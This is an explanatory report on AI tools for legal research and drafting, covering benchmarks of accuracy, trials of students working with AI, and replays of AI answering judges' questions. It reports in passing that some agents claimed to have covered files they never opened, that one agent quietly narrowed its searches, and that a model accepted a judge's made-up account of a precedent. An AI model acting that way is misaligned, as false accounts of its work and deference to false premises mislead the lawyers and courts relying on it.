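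STARA still missed about 7 percent, and a judge without Breyer's list to check against could not have known what was missing. A nearly complete list is enough for a dissent arguing that a ruling reaches too far, but a lawyer advising a particular official could not rely on that official's absence from it.

A second demonstration used Claude Fable 5 as an agent, with no special legal software. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, had withdrawn its regulations on environmental reviews, and the public had sent in 88,800 comments. American agencies must respond to significant objections, so a court may need to know what people objected to and whether the agency answered. Ho and Martin asked the agent to find this out. In 18 minutes it located the comments, planned its searches, downloaded more than 500,000 words and wrote a memorandum with quotations and exact references.

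The memorandum was a useful start, but the agent had not tried to read all 88,800 comments. Its log showed that it had taken only the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money. Ho and Martin give the example of an agent that searches for "law professors" but not "Sierra Club" and so misses an objection that only the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had raised. The quotations and references would all be accurate. A judge could detect the problem only by using the log to compare how many comments each search matched with how many the agent opened.

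### AI products against lawyers

The gaps in the Labor Department's survey and in Breyer's appendix show that it is fairer to compare a research tool with lawyers answering the same questions than to expect perfection. *VLAIR*, a report published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI, made that comparison with 200 questions on American law, most of them from large law firms. An American firm supplied lawyers experienced in research, who could use any resource except generative AI and had two weeks to answer. The AI products received each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

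| | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

The graders gave partial credit, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that four in five answers were fully correct. Partial credit probably hurt the lawyers, who wrote short, direct answers and lost marks for omitting points in the model answer. They received fewer zeros than the AI products. The lawyers scored higher on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that needed context, a comparison of several states' laws, or judgment in combining sources. On the questions where the AI products beat the lawyers, the average margin was 31 points, compared with 9 points where the lawyers won.

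ChatGPT searched the open web, while Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage are specialist legal products with their own databases. The databases made no difference to accuracy but somewhat improved the quality of sources. The specialist products averaged 76 percent on source quality, and ChatGPT scored 70 percent.

The market leaders, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not opt in and gave no reason, according to Legal Tech Monitor. A third large company, vLex, entered its product but withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for tools like its own. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then not wanted its results made public. Vals AI's terms allow this, which probably raises the published average, since companies with poor scores have more reason to withdraw. One or more of the participants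 were also Vals AI customers. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT and three smaller products could match lawyers on self-contained questions in July 2025, when the tests took place, but a firm that subscribes to Westlaw or Lexis cannot use them to judge the product it pays for.

### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that Vals AI has since built, with stricter marking. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 questions on American law, spending about four hours on each. An agent gets up to three hours per question to search the web and a public database of court decisions, read what it finds, and submit an answer. Each question has a list of criteria, nine on average. The main result is an all-pass score, which counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and every citation links to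 the source it names.

A system that met each of nine criteria 93 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet all nine only 52 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the thirteen models in the paper, earned 85 percent of the available marks but got only 43 percent of answers fully right. Without search or any other tools, it got 9 percent fully right.

One of the published questions concerns a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance firm bought the trailers and leased them to the company. Both trailers broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance firm. It can't, because under Virginia's version of the Uniform Commercial Code a business's promise to pay under this kind of lease becomes irrevocable once it accepts the goods. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight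 sources, all valid, but missed one required point. Kimi K2.6, after 174 steps, met every criterion but cited nothing. Both answers failed, but a supervising lawyer would have had to add the missing point to the first and find sources for the second.

Omissions caused far more failures than bad citations alone. Across all thirteen models, about 73 percent of answers failed. In 30 percent, the model missed a criterion that the lawyers had marked as most important, usually the central legal conclusion. Only 4 percent met every criterion and failed solely because of their citations. Other failed answers may also have contained bad citations, so 4 percent is not a hallucination rate.

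Models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, as the tenant's lawyer must with *Quick* and *Welsh*. They got 20 percent of these fully right, compared with 30 percent of the others, and every model showed a gap. More searching did not by itself improve results, with Kimi K2.6 averaging 112 tool calls per question and Claude Opus 4.8 only 29.

Newer models score higher. These are the leaders on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) page, updated on 5 November 2026. The scores are based on 208 of the company's private questions.

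| Model | All-pass score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.29% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.29% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |

Gemini led the three tied models by only one answer on 208 questions. The cost differences matter more, since Muse Spark matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about a fortieth of the price.

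A model, GPT-5.4, marks the answers. In a trial on 45 answers, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87 percent of the time on whether the whole answer passed, nearly as often as the individual lawyers did, and it was slightly too strict. It is less clear what a good lawyer would score, because Drozdov and colleagues give no human result. The lawyers in the 2025 comparison tended to leave points out, so they might well have done badly under all-pass marking. A score of 55 percent therefore does not show that the best models are worse than lawyers, but someone still has to check the answers, because nearly half lack something an expert considers essential or cite a source that fails the check.

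Scores also vary by subject. Averaged across all the models on the page, 49 percent of answers on health law passed, but only 16 percent on family law, where the best model scored 45 percent. The family law figures are rough, since the category has only 22 questions, but they matter because child custody is one of the subjects on which Stanford HAI expects people to use ordinary chatbots instead of lawyers.

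### Colombian law from memory

Almost all of this evidence concerns American law, which models can learn from an enormous amount of English text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines Colombia, which has far less coverage. An earlier review by Manrique and other colleagues found 41 collections of legal test questions. Only six were from Latin America, and all six were about Brazil. Yet about a third of the 3,152 employees surveyed in Colombia's judicial system had already used AI, most often ChatGPT.

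The new benchmark has 1,042 questions in ten areas of law, written mainly by law students and the project's legal team and reviewed by specialists. Fifteen models answered them without any search tool. On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right. When the models had to write their own answers, none averaged more than 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures factual agreement with an expert's answer. A sound answer loses marks if it includes different details from the expert's, so a score of 0.45 does not mean that 45 percent of the answers were right. On a sample of 350 questions, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong authority or did not exist.

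This doesn't prove that models know Colombian law less well than American law, because nobody has given them matching questions on both. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9 percent on Legal Research Bench without tools, which suggests that memory is a poor source for American law as well. A search tool should help in Colombia too, if it has a good database of Colombian law. Several of the hardest questions depended on a recent ruling or a specific document that the models had not seen.

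Checking one model's answer against another's is a limited safeguard, because both may make the same mistake. On the multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen models was right 84 percent of the time, less often than Gemini alone.

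## The Legal Agent Benchmark: can AI finish a whole piece of legal work?

A lawyer who has found the law still has to turn it into a memo, contract or court filing that a client can use. In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark to test whether AI can do this work. The benchmark gives an agent a folder of documents and a short instruction, requires a finished piece of work, and grades it against a list of requirements. By November the leading model on one version met 96 percent of the requirements overall, but it met every requirement in only about a quarter of tasks.

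### A $458 million acquisition

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 grading criteria. Harvey divided real client matters into the jobs that a partner would give a junior lawyer. The instructions average fifty words and state what the partner needs but not how to produce it.

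In a sample task, a buyer is about to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. The partner wants a memo on change-of-control provisions, which let the other party end a contract or change its terms if the company is sold. The folder holds eight important contracts, along with papers that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan. The agent has to work out which files are relevant, rate each risk, recommend what to do about it, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

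Harvey planted nine legal issues in these documents, and the grading list has 57 criteria. One requires the memo to point out that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder criteria require it to add up the financial exposure and to reconcile contracts that define "change of control" differently. A model marks each criterion pass or fail.

The agent gets only what is in the folder. Drozdov and colleagues point out that in their own Legal Research Bench, by contrast, the agent has to find the law itself. In the mouldy flat example, the folder would contain the tenancy agreement, the letters and perhaps a surveyor's report, and the agent would have to draft a defence.

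### Why Harvey gives no partial credit

Like Legal Research Bench, Harvey's benchmark uses all-pass scoring. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report finding eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80 percent useful. Either missing risk could change the price, force the lawyers to redo the analysis, or surface after the deal closes, when it is too late to renegotiate.

This is a good argument if the client will rely on the memo as it stands. But at large firms a partner reads the junior lawyer's draft, and one who knows the field might fix two omissions in ten minutes. The all-pass score therefore indicates how often a firm could safely send the work out unread, while the share of criteria met is a better guide to the quality of a draft. Neither measures how long a lawyer would need to find and fix the problems.

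### From 7 percent to 27 percent, on different tests

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published on 26 May, reported low scores. Claude Opus 4.7 led, passing 7.1 percent of tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 2.1 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8 percent. Two testing companies then ran their own versions on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2 percent, almost double the next best score, while 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. On 19 November, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.08 percent. Artificial Analysis has since replaced its version with a stricter one, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, on which a legal version of OpenAI's Astra leads.

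| Version | Leading model | Tasks passed | Criteria met | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | – | $50.90 |
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% | $18.90 |
| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% | 96.30% | $10.55 |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | $7.33 |

Models have clearly improved since May, but these figures can't show by how much, because the tests differ. In July Artificial Analysis ran the models in its own software, used a single model as the judge, and rejected work saved under the wrong filename. Vals AI uses Harvey's software with some repairs, and averages the pass rates from two judges. It warns that its scores are not comparable with Artificial Analysis's, or even with scores from the earlier version of its own test.

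Between versions, Harvey also removed 17 impossible criteria from the private tasks. Under all-pass scoring, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. If each of the 17 was in a different task, 14 percent of the test had been impossible to pass. Some of the rise in scores since the summer may come from this change.

The stricter version from Artificial Analysis also checks for hallucinations. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Vals AI's version penalizes such a statement only if a criterion covers it. The two companies therefore rank some of the same models in a different order.

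| Model | Vals AI score | Artificial Analysis v1.1 score | Serious hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The hallucination check probably explains why Muse Spark 1.3 scored only 8.9 percent. It met 96.0 percent of the criteria, more than Astra for Law 6.2 did, but made 1.68 serious false statements per task. A long memo that covers every possible point will satisfy many criteria, but it also gives the model more chances to say something untrue. The check can't explain every difference, since Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better on the stricter test.

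Small leads mean little on any version of the benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.08 percent equals 32.5 of the 120 tasks, averaged over the two judges, and the two models tied behind it passed 30 tasks. A different selection of tasks could easily reverse that order.

### How 94 percent of the criteria becomes 14 percent of the tasks

In July Claude Fable 5 met 93.6 percent of the criteria but fully passed only 17 of 120 tasks. The public tasks average 60 criteria each (75,000 divided by 1,250). Suppose the private tasks are similar, and that the model has a 93.6 percent chance of meeting each criterion, regardless of how it does on the others. Its chance of meeting all 60 is then

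0.936^60 ≈ 0.019,

or just under 2 percent. That would be about two tasks out of 120.

The model passed 17, so its errors must cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others. This is plausible because the criteria depend on one another. An agent that overlooks the Pinnacle licence will also fail to rate the risk, put a figure on it and recommend a response, so it may miss five criteria through one oversight. List length also matters. At the same accuracy, the model would pass 27 percent of tasks with only 20 criteria (0.936^20), so a few short lists would raise the average even if errors were independent.

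The model misses about four criteria per task on average, or between four and five in the tasks it fails. Nothing in a memo shows whether it is one of the 17 good ones, so a lawyer has to review all 120. Spot checks are not much help. If a memo has four faults among 60 points and the lawyer checks ten at random, there is a 47 percent chance of finding none of the faults.

The reviewer's task is even harder than that calculation suggests, because the reviewer doesn't have the list of 60 points and can discover a missing contract only by going back to the folder. Improving the model doesn't remove this problem quickly, because if errors are independent, an agent would have to meet 99.8 percent of the criteria to complete nine tasks in ten.

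### What the successful agents did

Harvey records each step an agent takes, including opening a file, searching, running code, drafting, checking and editing. Grupen and colleagues compared these records with the results. Agents that checked a draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average. Those that checked a draft, whether or not they revised it, scored 0.8 points higher, and those that read more than 90 percent of the documents before drafting scored 0.4 points higher. Agents that never went back to their first draft scored 1.2 points lower, and those that ran five or more tool calls at once scored half a point lower.

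These differences are large given that the best score is 7.1 percent, but they are only correlations. Claude Opus 4.7 revised its drafts more visibly than other models and also scored highest, so part of the apparent benefit of revising may come from that model's other strengths.

*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) is more informative because it holds the model fixed. Geng and Liu ran agents on the benchmark 12,510 times, and even the strongest standard set-up completed only about one task in eight. Roughly two thirds of the failures fell into five groups: missing facts, wrong numbers or dates, misuse of legal rules, documents in the wrong form, and incomplete coverage. Some agents claimed to have covered files that they had never opened. Checking an agent's log can reveal this, as it did with the 88,800 environmental comments.

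Geng and Liu then gave the same models written procedures for each type of task, and tools that checked dates, sums and citations before a model could finish. The share of criteria met rose by 7 to 14 points. One of the weaker models completed 42 tasks, up from 14, and another completed 137, up from 47. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help, and sometimes made them stick to a wrong approach. The procedures may not transfer well to other work, since there are 1,251 of them for a benchmark of about 1,250 tasks. However, Geng and Liu did not allow them to contain any task's facts or grading criteria.

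Harvey has instead changed the models. In August 2026, it described how it trained Tenet, a model based on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Tenet attempted about 1,750 tasks built like those in the benchmark, many times over, and another model graded each attempt. The training rewarded it for the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for perfect work. Its all-pass score on the private tasks rose by 9 points, almost doubling. Tenet may partly have learned what Harvey's grading lists tend to include. But it also improved on other companies' contract and corporate law tests, which were not used in its training, so it seems to have learned something more general.

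The benchmark's folders are small compared with those in a big acquisition. Harvey has a harder set of tasks in which the documents run to as many as 80 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 60 million words. No standard system met more than 43.8 percent of the criteria on these tasks, while a specially trained model that divided the reading among several agents met 60.1 percent.

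### Cost and time

In May, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes per task. On Vals AI's November version of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon took 29 minutes. Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open tied for second place with 25.00 percent, but Muse Ember took six minutes and cost $0.12 per task, while Muse Spark Open took almost four hours and cost $13.63.

For a law firm, even the higher of those prices is small compared with the cost of review. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) values the time of lawyers at its partner firms at $1,000 an hour, or about $17 a minute. If a cheap model's memo takes one extra minute to check, that minute costs more than the $10.55 price of running Gemini 4 Argon on the whole task. Nobody running the Legal Agent Benchmark has yet measured review time, so firms can't tell from these leaderboards which model would save them the most money.

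### Would a lawyer pass?

None of the published versions includes a score for human lawyers, so the 27 percent pass rate can't be compared with theirs. An experienced lawyer given the Crestview folder might also leave out one of the 57 points, and tests that include lawyers suggest that many would. According to HumanSignal, whose software the testers used, a separate benchmark of contract drafting found lawyers' first drafts reliable in 56.7 percent of tasks, and some AI tools did better. Thomson Reuters (2026) had experienced attorneys review its CoCounsel product on 50 tasks that it estimated would take a lawyer six hours each. They judged the AI's answer stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40 percent of the tasks. Both figures come from companies with something to sell, and neither test used Harvey's scoring, so they don't show how lawyers would do on this benchmark.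 Harvey could find out by paying a few dozen lawyers to attempt the private tasks.

All-pass scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails just 1 percent of the criteria that a memo has met. A perfect memo with 60 criteria would then pass only 55 percent of the time (0.99^60). Wrongly passing criteria has the opposite effect, but a flawed memo passes only if the judge misses every fault. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis now average results from two or three judges, which makes the score depend less on any one judge but doesn't remove errors that the judges share. For example, Vals AI found that a software problem kept the judges from seeing tracked changes in Word files, so they couldn't properly grade edits to a contract.

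The criteria also differ in importance. They cover formatting as well as legal conclusions, and a memo with a badly formatted table fails just as completely as one that overlooks a $50 million contract. Weighting the criteria would help, but lawyers would have to agree on the weights.

Yang and colleagues question whether grading lists capture what lawyers value at all. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 tasks from an older Harvey test three times each, using prompts designed to produce different levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored the answers against grading lists and also compared them in pairs. They favoured the answer intended to be better in 67 percent of the paired comparisons, but their list scores put it ahead only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Scoring with the lists also took more than twice as long as comparing pairs.

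That result may not carry over to the Legal Agent Benchmark. The older lists award points for style and deduct them for errors. The "better" answers also counted as better only because the prompts aimed to make them so, a method that one experienced attorney had approved. But Harvey supplied both the tasks and one of the paper's authors, so the criticism does not come from a competitor. The result at least suggests that a memo that meets all 57 criteria may not be the one a partner would choose.

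In LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi calls the benchmark the most ambitious public attempt yet to measure how AI handles whole pieces of legal work. He also points out that Harvey is a vendor, and that the tasks reflect its choices about what counts as good legal work. Outsiders can check those choices in the public set, because Harvey has published its tasks and criteria.

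### Trials of people working with AI

Lawyers will be reviewing and revising AI's work for some time, so it matters how well people work with these tools. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes an experiment in which some law students used GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and others worked without it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

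A second trial, in October and November 2024, tested two newer kinds of tool. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. The 127 participants, students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, each completed six assignments, such as an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), Michigan's law school magazine, each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, assigned at random. This design reduces the risk that a stronger group of students skewed the comparison.

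LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the detailed results from the draft.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 11 | 3 |

Much of the gain in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments, which GPT-4 had not reliably done. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract students had to draft. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear gain only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document in front of them.

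If all the students finished, they used each tool on about 250 assignments, so 11 hallucinations is roughly one for every 23 assignments. Students using Vincent AI produced no more hallucinations than students working without AI. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and the makers of the tools provided free access but no money.

### Does early help weaken later reasoning?

A lawyer who lets AI do the first read of a file might understand it less well afterwards. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested this in a trial with about 100 Minnesota students, published in April 2026. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the trial's four stages, which all concerned an obscure topic, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property.

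1. Students had up to 75 minutes to turn five sources into a memo on the rule. Half of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without the sources or AI.
3. Everyone spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise that second memo in 20 minutes.

The students who used AI in the first stage wrote memos that were 50 to 70 percent better, and wrote them faster, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They understood the material no worse than the other students in the second stage, and did better than them in the third, when nobody had AI.

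The researchers suggest that early help gave these students a stronger foundation for their own analysis. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that students could consult their first memo during the third stage, so the AI group had better notes. The multiple-choice test is a better measure of understanding because students took it without notes, and it showed no harm.

In the last stage, students with weak drafts tended to improve and students with strong drafts often got worse. AI may have replaced good analysis with average analysis, especially under a 20-minute limit. But some of this pattern would appear without AI, because a very high mark usually reflects some luck in the writing or the grading, and the next mark tends to be closer to the average. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

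### Checking work against a fixed list

The study closest to a lawyer's review of AI output concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, but only if the papers meet certain legal requirements. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of them and reduced the amount in 10 percent. Another 32 percent contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct first.

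Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that goes through seven requirements, recommends a finding on each, and highlights the passage or table it relies on. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. It helped most where students would otherwise have had to search long files, and errors on one such requirement fell by 62 percent. The students had more time than court staff do, so the effect in a real courthouse could be larger or smaller.

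The highlighting may matter more than the recommendation. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Nielsen and others, in which 206 law students read legal complaints with help from AI. Highlighted passages cut their time by 30 percent with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone made no difference to speed or quality.

The Los Angeles assistant can also reveal an omission, because it reports on every requirement, including those for which it finds no evidence. It has a list of requirements to check because California's legislature and courts had already decided what the papers must contain. The lawyer checking the Crestview memo has no such list, and a large part of the job is working out which nine issues belong on it.

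## Williams v. Reed replayed: an AI model answers the Supreme Court's questions

An advocate answering a judge has only a few seconds and can't revise the answer as a lawyer would revise a memo. In July 2025 Adam Unikowsky, a Supreme Court litigator at the law firm Jenner & Block, tested whether an AI model could do this part of the job. He gave Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model at the time, the justices' questions from Williams v. Reed, a case he had argued and won, and compared its answers with his own.

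### Twenty-one claims for unemployment benefits

*Williams v. Reed*, a 2025 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned 21 people in Alabama who had applied for unemployment benefits and said the state was unlawfully slow in processing their claims. One alleged that he had tried to appeal, followed up many times by email and phone, and never got a hearing. They sued in state court under Section 1983, an 1871 federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their federal rights. They asked for an order requiring the state to decide their claims promptly.

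Alabama's courts dismissed the case because state law required claimants to finish the administrative process before suing. Claimants therefore could not sue over delays that kept them from finishing it. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the claimants, holding that a state cannot use such a requirement to make its officials immune from claims about delay.

### Claude's answers

Unikowsky writes in *Automating oral argument* that he gave Claude the briefs and main precedents, added a few tips on arguing in the Supreme Court, and asked it the questions the justices had asked him in October 2024. ElevenLabs software read the answers in a synthetic voice based loosely on his own, and he spliced them into the Court's recording between the justices' questions.

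He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". He thought Claude gave clear, responsive answers, steered hostile questions back to its main themes, and made several arguments he had not thought of. It missed the point of a few questions, as human lawyers do. In Law360's *Top Supreme Court Atty Touts AI Version Of Own Argument* (2025), he rated many of the answers "as good or better than mine" and admitted to getting tangled up in a few of his own.

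His main explanation is speed. To illustrate it, he made up a question that no justice had asked: name three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supports the claimants. The amendment has nothing to do with the case, and Claude resisted until he told it that this was a direct order. It then gave three reasons:

1. The amendment gives states special power over alcohol, which shows that the Constitution draws clear lines between state and federal authority. Where federal civil rights are at stake, the line favours federal law.
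2. The amendment shows that explicit text can displace the usual rules, just as Section 1983 "explicitly overrides state procedural rules".
3. The amendment reflects a judgment about which institutions suit which tasks. In 1871 Congress judged that state institutions could not be trusted to protect federal rights.

Unikowsky doubts that he could have done better in six hours. The answer is impressive as improvisation because it brings an irrelevant topic back to the client's case three times. But its second reason misstates the law, since Section 1983 does not mention state procedural rules. Earlier Supreme Court decisions had held that the statute displaces some of those rules, and the justices split over whether it displaced Alabama's. A justice would probably have asked where the statute says so.

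In Above the Law's *You Can Replace Supreme Court Lawyers With AI Now. Honestly, That Tracks*, Joe Patrice objects to the AI's fluency. He argues that if the briefs do most of the persuading, oral argument may be useful mainly because it is unrehearsed. An advocate's hesitation over a hard hypothetical reveals a weak point in the argument that a system with a smooth answer every time would conceal.

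### What the replay left out

Unikowsky graded the contest himself. He had no obvious motive to understate his own performance, but he is an AI enthusiast who wants courts to let AI argue cases or feed answers to lawyers as they argue. One federal judge has since banned the second practice in her courtroom, according to *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026).

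*Kagan Says She Was Impressed by AI Bot Claude’s Legal Analysis* (2025) reports that Justice Elena Kagan was praising Claude's analysis of the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Ho and Martin quote her as saying that Claude did an "exceptional job", but they link the remark to *Williams v. Reed*, which had nothing to do with that clause. Above the Law traces her comment to an earlier post by Unikowsky, in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, analysed the law after *Smith v. Arizona*. Her praise was for that written analysis, so it isn't an independent opinion on the replay, and she added that she still thought she was better than Claude at argument.

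The bigger weakness is that no justice could respond to anything Claude said. In a real hearing, each answer shapes the next question. Unikowsky dropped a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, but a real justice would have asked something else at those points, perhaps something harder. The justices had asked the remaining questions in response to Unikowsky's own answers, so they could not probe weaknesses found only in Claude's. Unikowsky also tidied the transcript and edited the audio, which makes the recording a poor guide to how a live system would handle interruptions.

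The model may have had another advantage. The argument had been public for nine months and the ruling for more than four, so either could have been in its training data. Unikowsky does not discuss this possibility.

He argues that a system that beats people on very hard questions should also beat them on easier ones, just as a computer that can multiply 100-digit numbers can multiply 2-digit ones. This holds if the questions differ only in how much thinking they need. But the most important questions in a hearing often require the advocate to decide how much to concede. In *Williams*, for example, he told the justices that people who bring a due process claim without finishing the state's procedure will usually lose, except in the unusual case where they are challenging their inability to finish it. The concession did little harm to his clients, because theirs was the unusual case, and it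 probably reassured justices who were worried about a flood of premature claims. The Court quoted it in a footnote that limits its ruling.

In a better test, retired judges would question a model and a human advocate on the same new case, asking as many follow-ups as they liked. Other lawyers could then grade the two transcripts without knowing which was which.

### A false account of a precedent

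Ho and Martin, of Stanford, repeated the experiment with newer technology for a conference of federal judges in July 2026. They used *TikTok v. Garland*, a challenge to a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The challengers relied on *Lamont*, a Supreme Court decision protecting Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. The model's first reply included arguments for distinguishing *Lamont* that the government's lawyer, Daniel Tenny, developed in the real hearing only after Judge Sri Srinivasan had pressed him.

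An advocate who can do that in a new case has a valuable skill. But this hearing took place in September 2024, and the recording and ruling had been public for well over a year, so the model may have learned from Tenny's later answers or from the judges' response to them.

The model did worse when a question attributed a made-up holding to *Holder*, a leading decision on how far courts should defer to Congress and the president over threats to national security. It accepted the false description and built its answer on it, a clear case of sycophancy. Ho and Martin do not say how many such questions they tried, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

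Unikowsky had argued that hallucination matters less in oral argument because the advocate should stick to the briefs and the cases cited in them. That is reasonable for errors the model introduces, but sticking to the briefs offers little protection against an error the judge introduces. If the judge in the mouldy flat case asked, "*Quick* held that a landlord never has to deal with condensation, whatever the tenancy agreement says. Why should I make an exception for your client?", the right reply would be that *Quick* held no such thing. It decided what "repair" means, and this tenant's agreement also promises "good condition". An advocate who accepts the judge's premise gives up her best argument and pleads for an exception the tenant does not need.

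Someone using a research tool can check its answer before relying on it, but the judge and the other side hear an advocate's answer immediately. The judge may treat a bad answer as a concession, which is hard to withdraw, as Mrs Welsh's barrister found on appeal. Human advocates also find it awkward to contradict a judge, but they are trained to do it politely. A model that answers an absurd question because a user calls it a direct order may be even more likely to defer to a judge.

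### Simulated judges

Ho and Martin also had a model write questions for the judges to ask. When they showed the conference one real question and one generated one, the audience was divided over which was human. But the model gave each issue about the same share of the questions as it had in the briefs, whereas judges often use a hearing to explore what the parties have played down or avoided. Judges also build on one another's questions, which the model did not do.

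In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale, as practice for advocates. A moot court is a rehearsal in which other people play the judges. The researchers built simulated Supreme Court justices and tested them on transcripts from 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. They divided the transcripts into 168 sections, each beginning with a different advocate's opening statement. The simulator received the facts, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to produce what that justice would say.

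They used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some simulators had only a prompt, which could include a profile of the justice or an instruction to challenge every logical error. Others were agents that could search the case documents and look up the justice's voting record.

A good question can differ from the one the justice really asked, so Zhang and colleagues evaluated the simulators on both realism and usefulness for training. For realism, they tested whether people found the questions believable and whether the simulated justice reacted when an advocate behaved outrageously. For usefulness, they assessed the legal issues raised, the variety of questions, the simulators' ability to spot bad logic, and the toughness of the tone.

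People often found the simulated questions more realistic than the real ones. In paired comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win, the Gemini agent won 56 percent of the time and the justices' actual words won 41 percent. These results don't show that Gemini asks better questions than the justices, because some of the justices' remarks are housekeeping, which looks dull beside a pointed legal question, and none of the raters had argued an appeal.

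To measure how well the simulators anticipated legal issues, Zhang and colleagues took 30 sections and had GPT-4o list the issues that came up in each. Each simulator then produced 27 questions in response to the opening statement, three for each justice. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the issues, but the best reached only 41 percent when a question had to cover every part of an issue. In one example, the issue was whether decisions by a tax appeals office are formal and binding or informal with no future effect. A simulated justice asked why one such decision could not be appealed, which was on topic but did not require the advocate to say which kind of decision it was.

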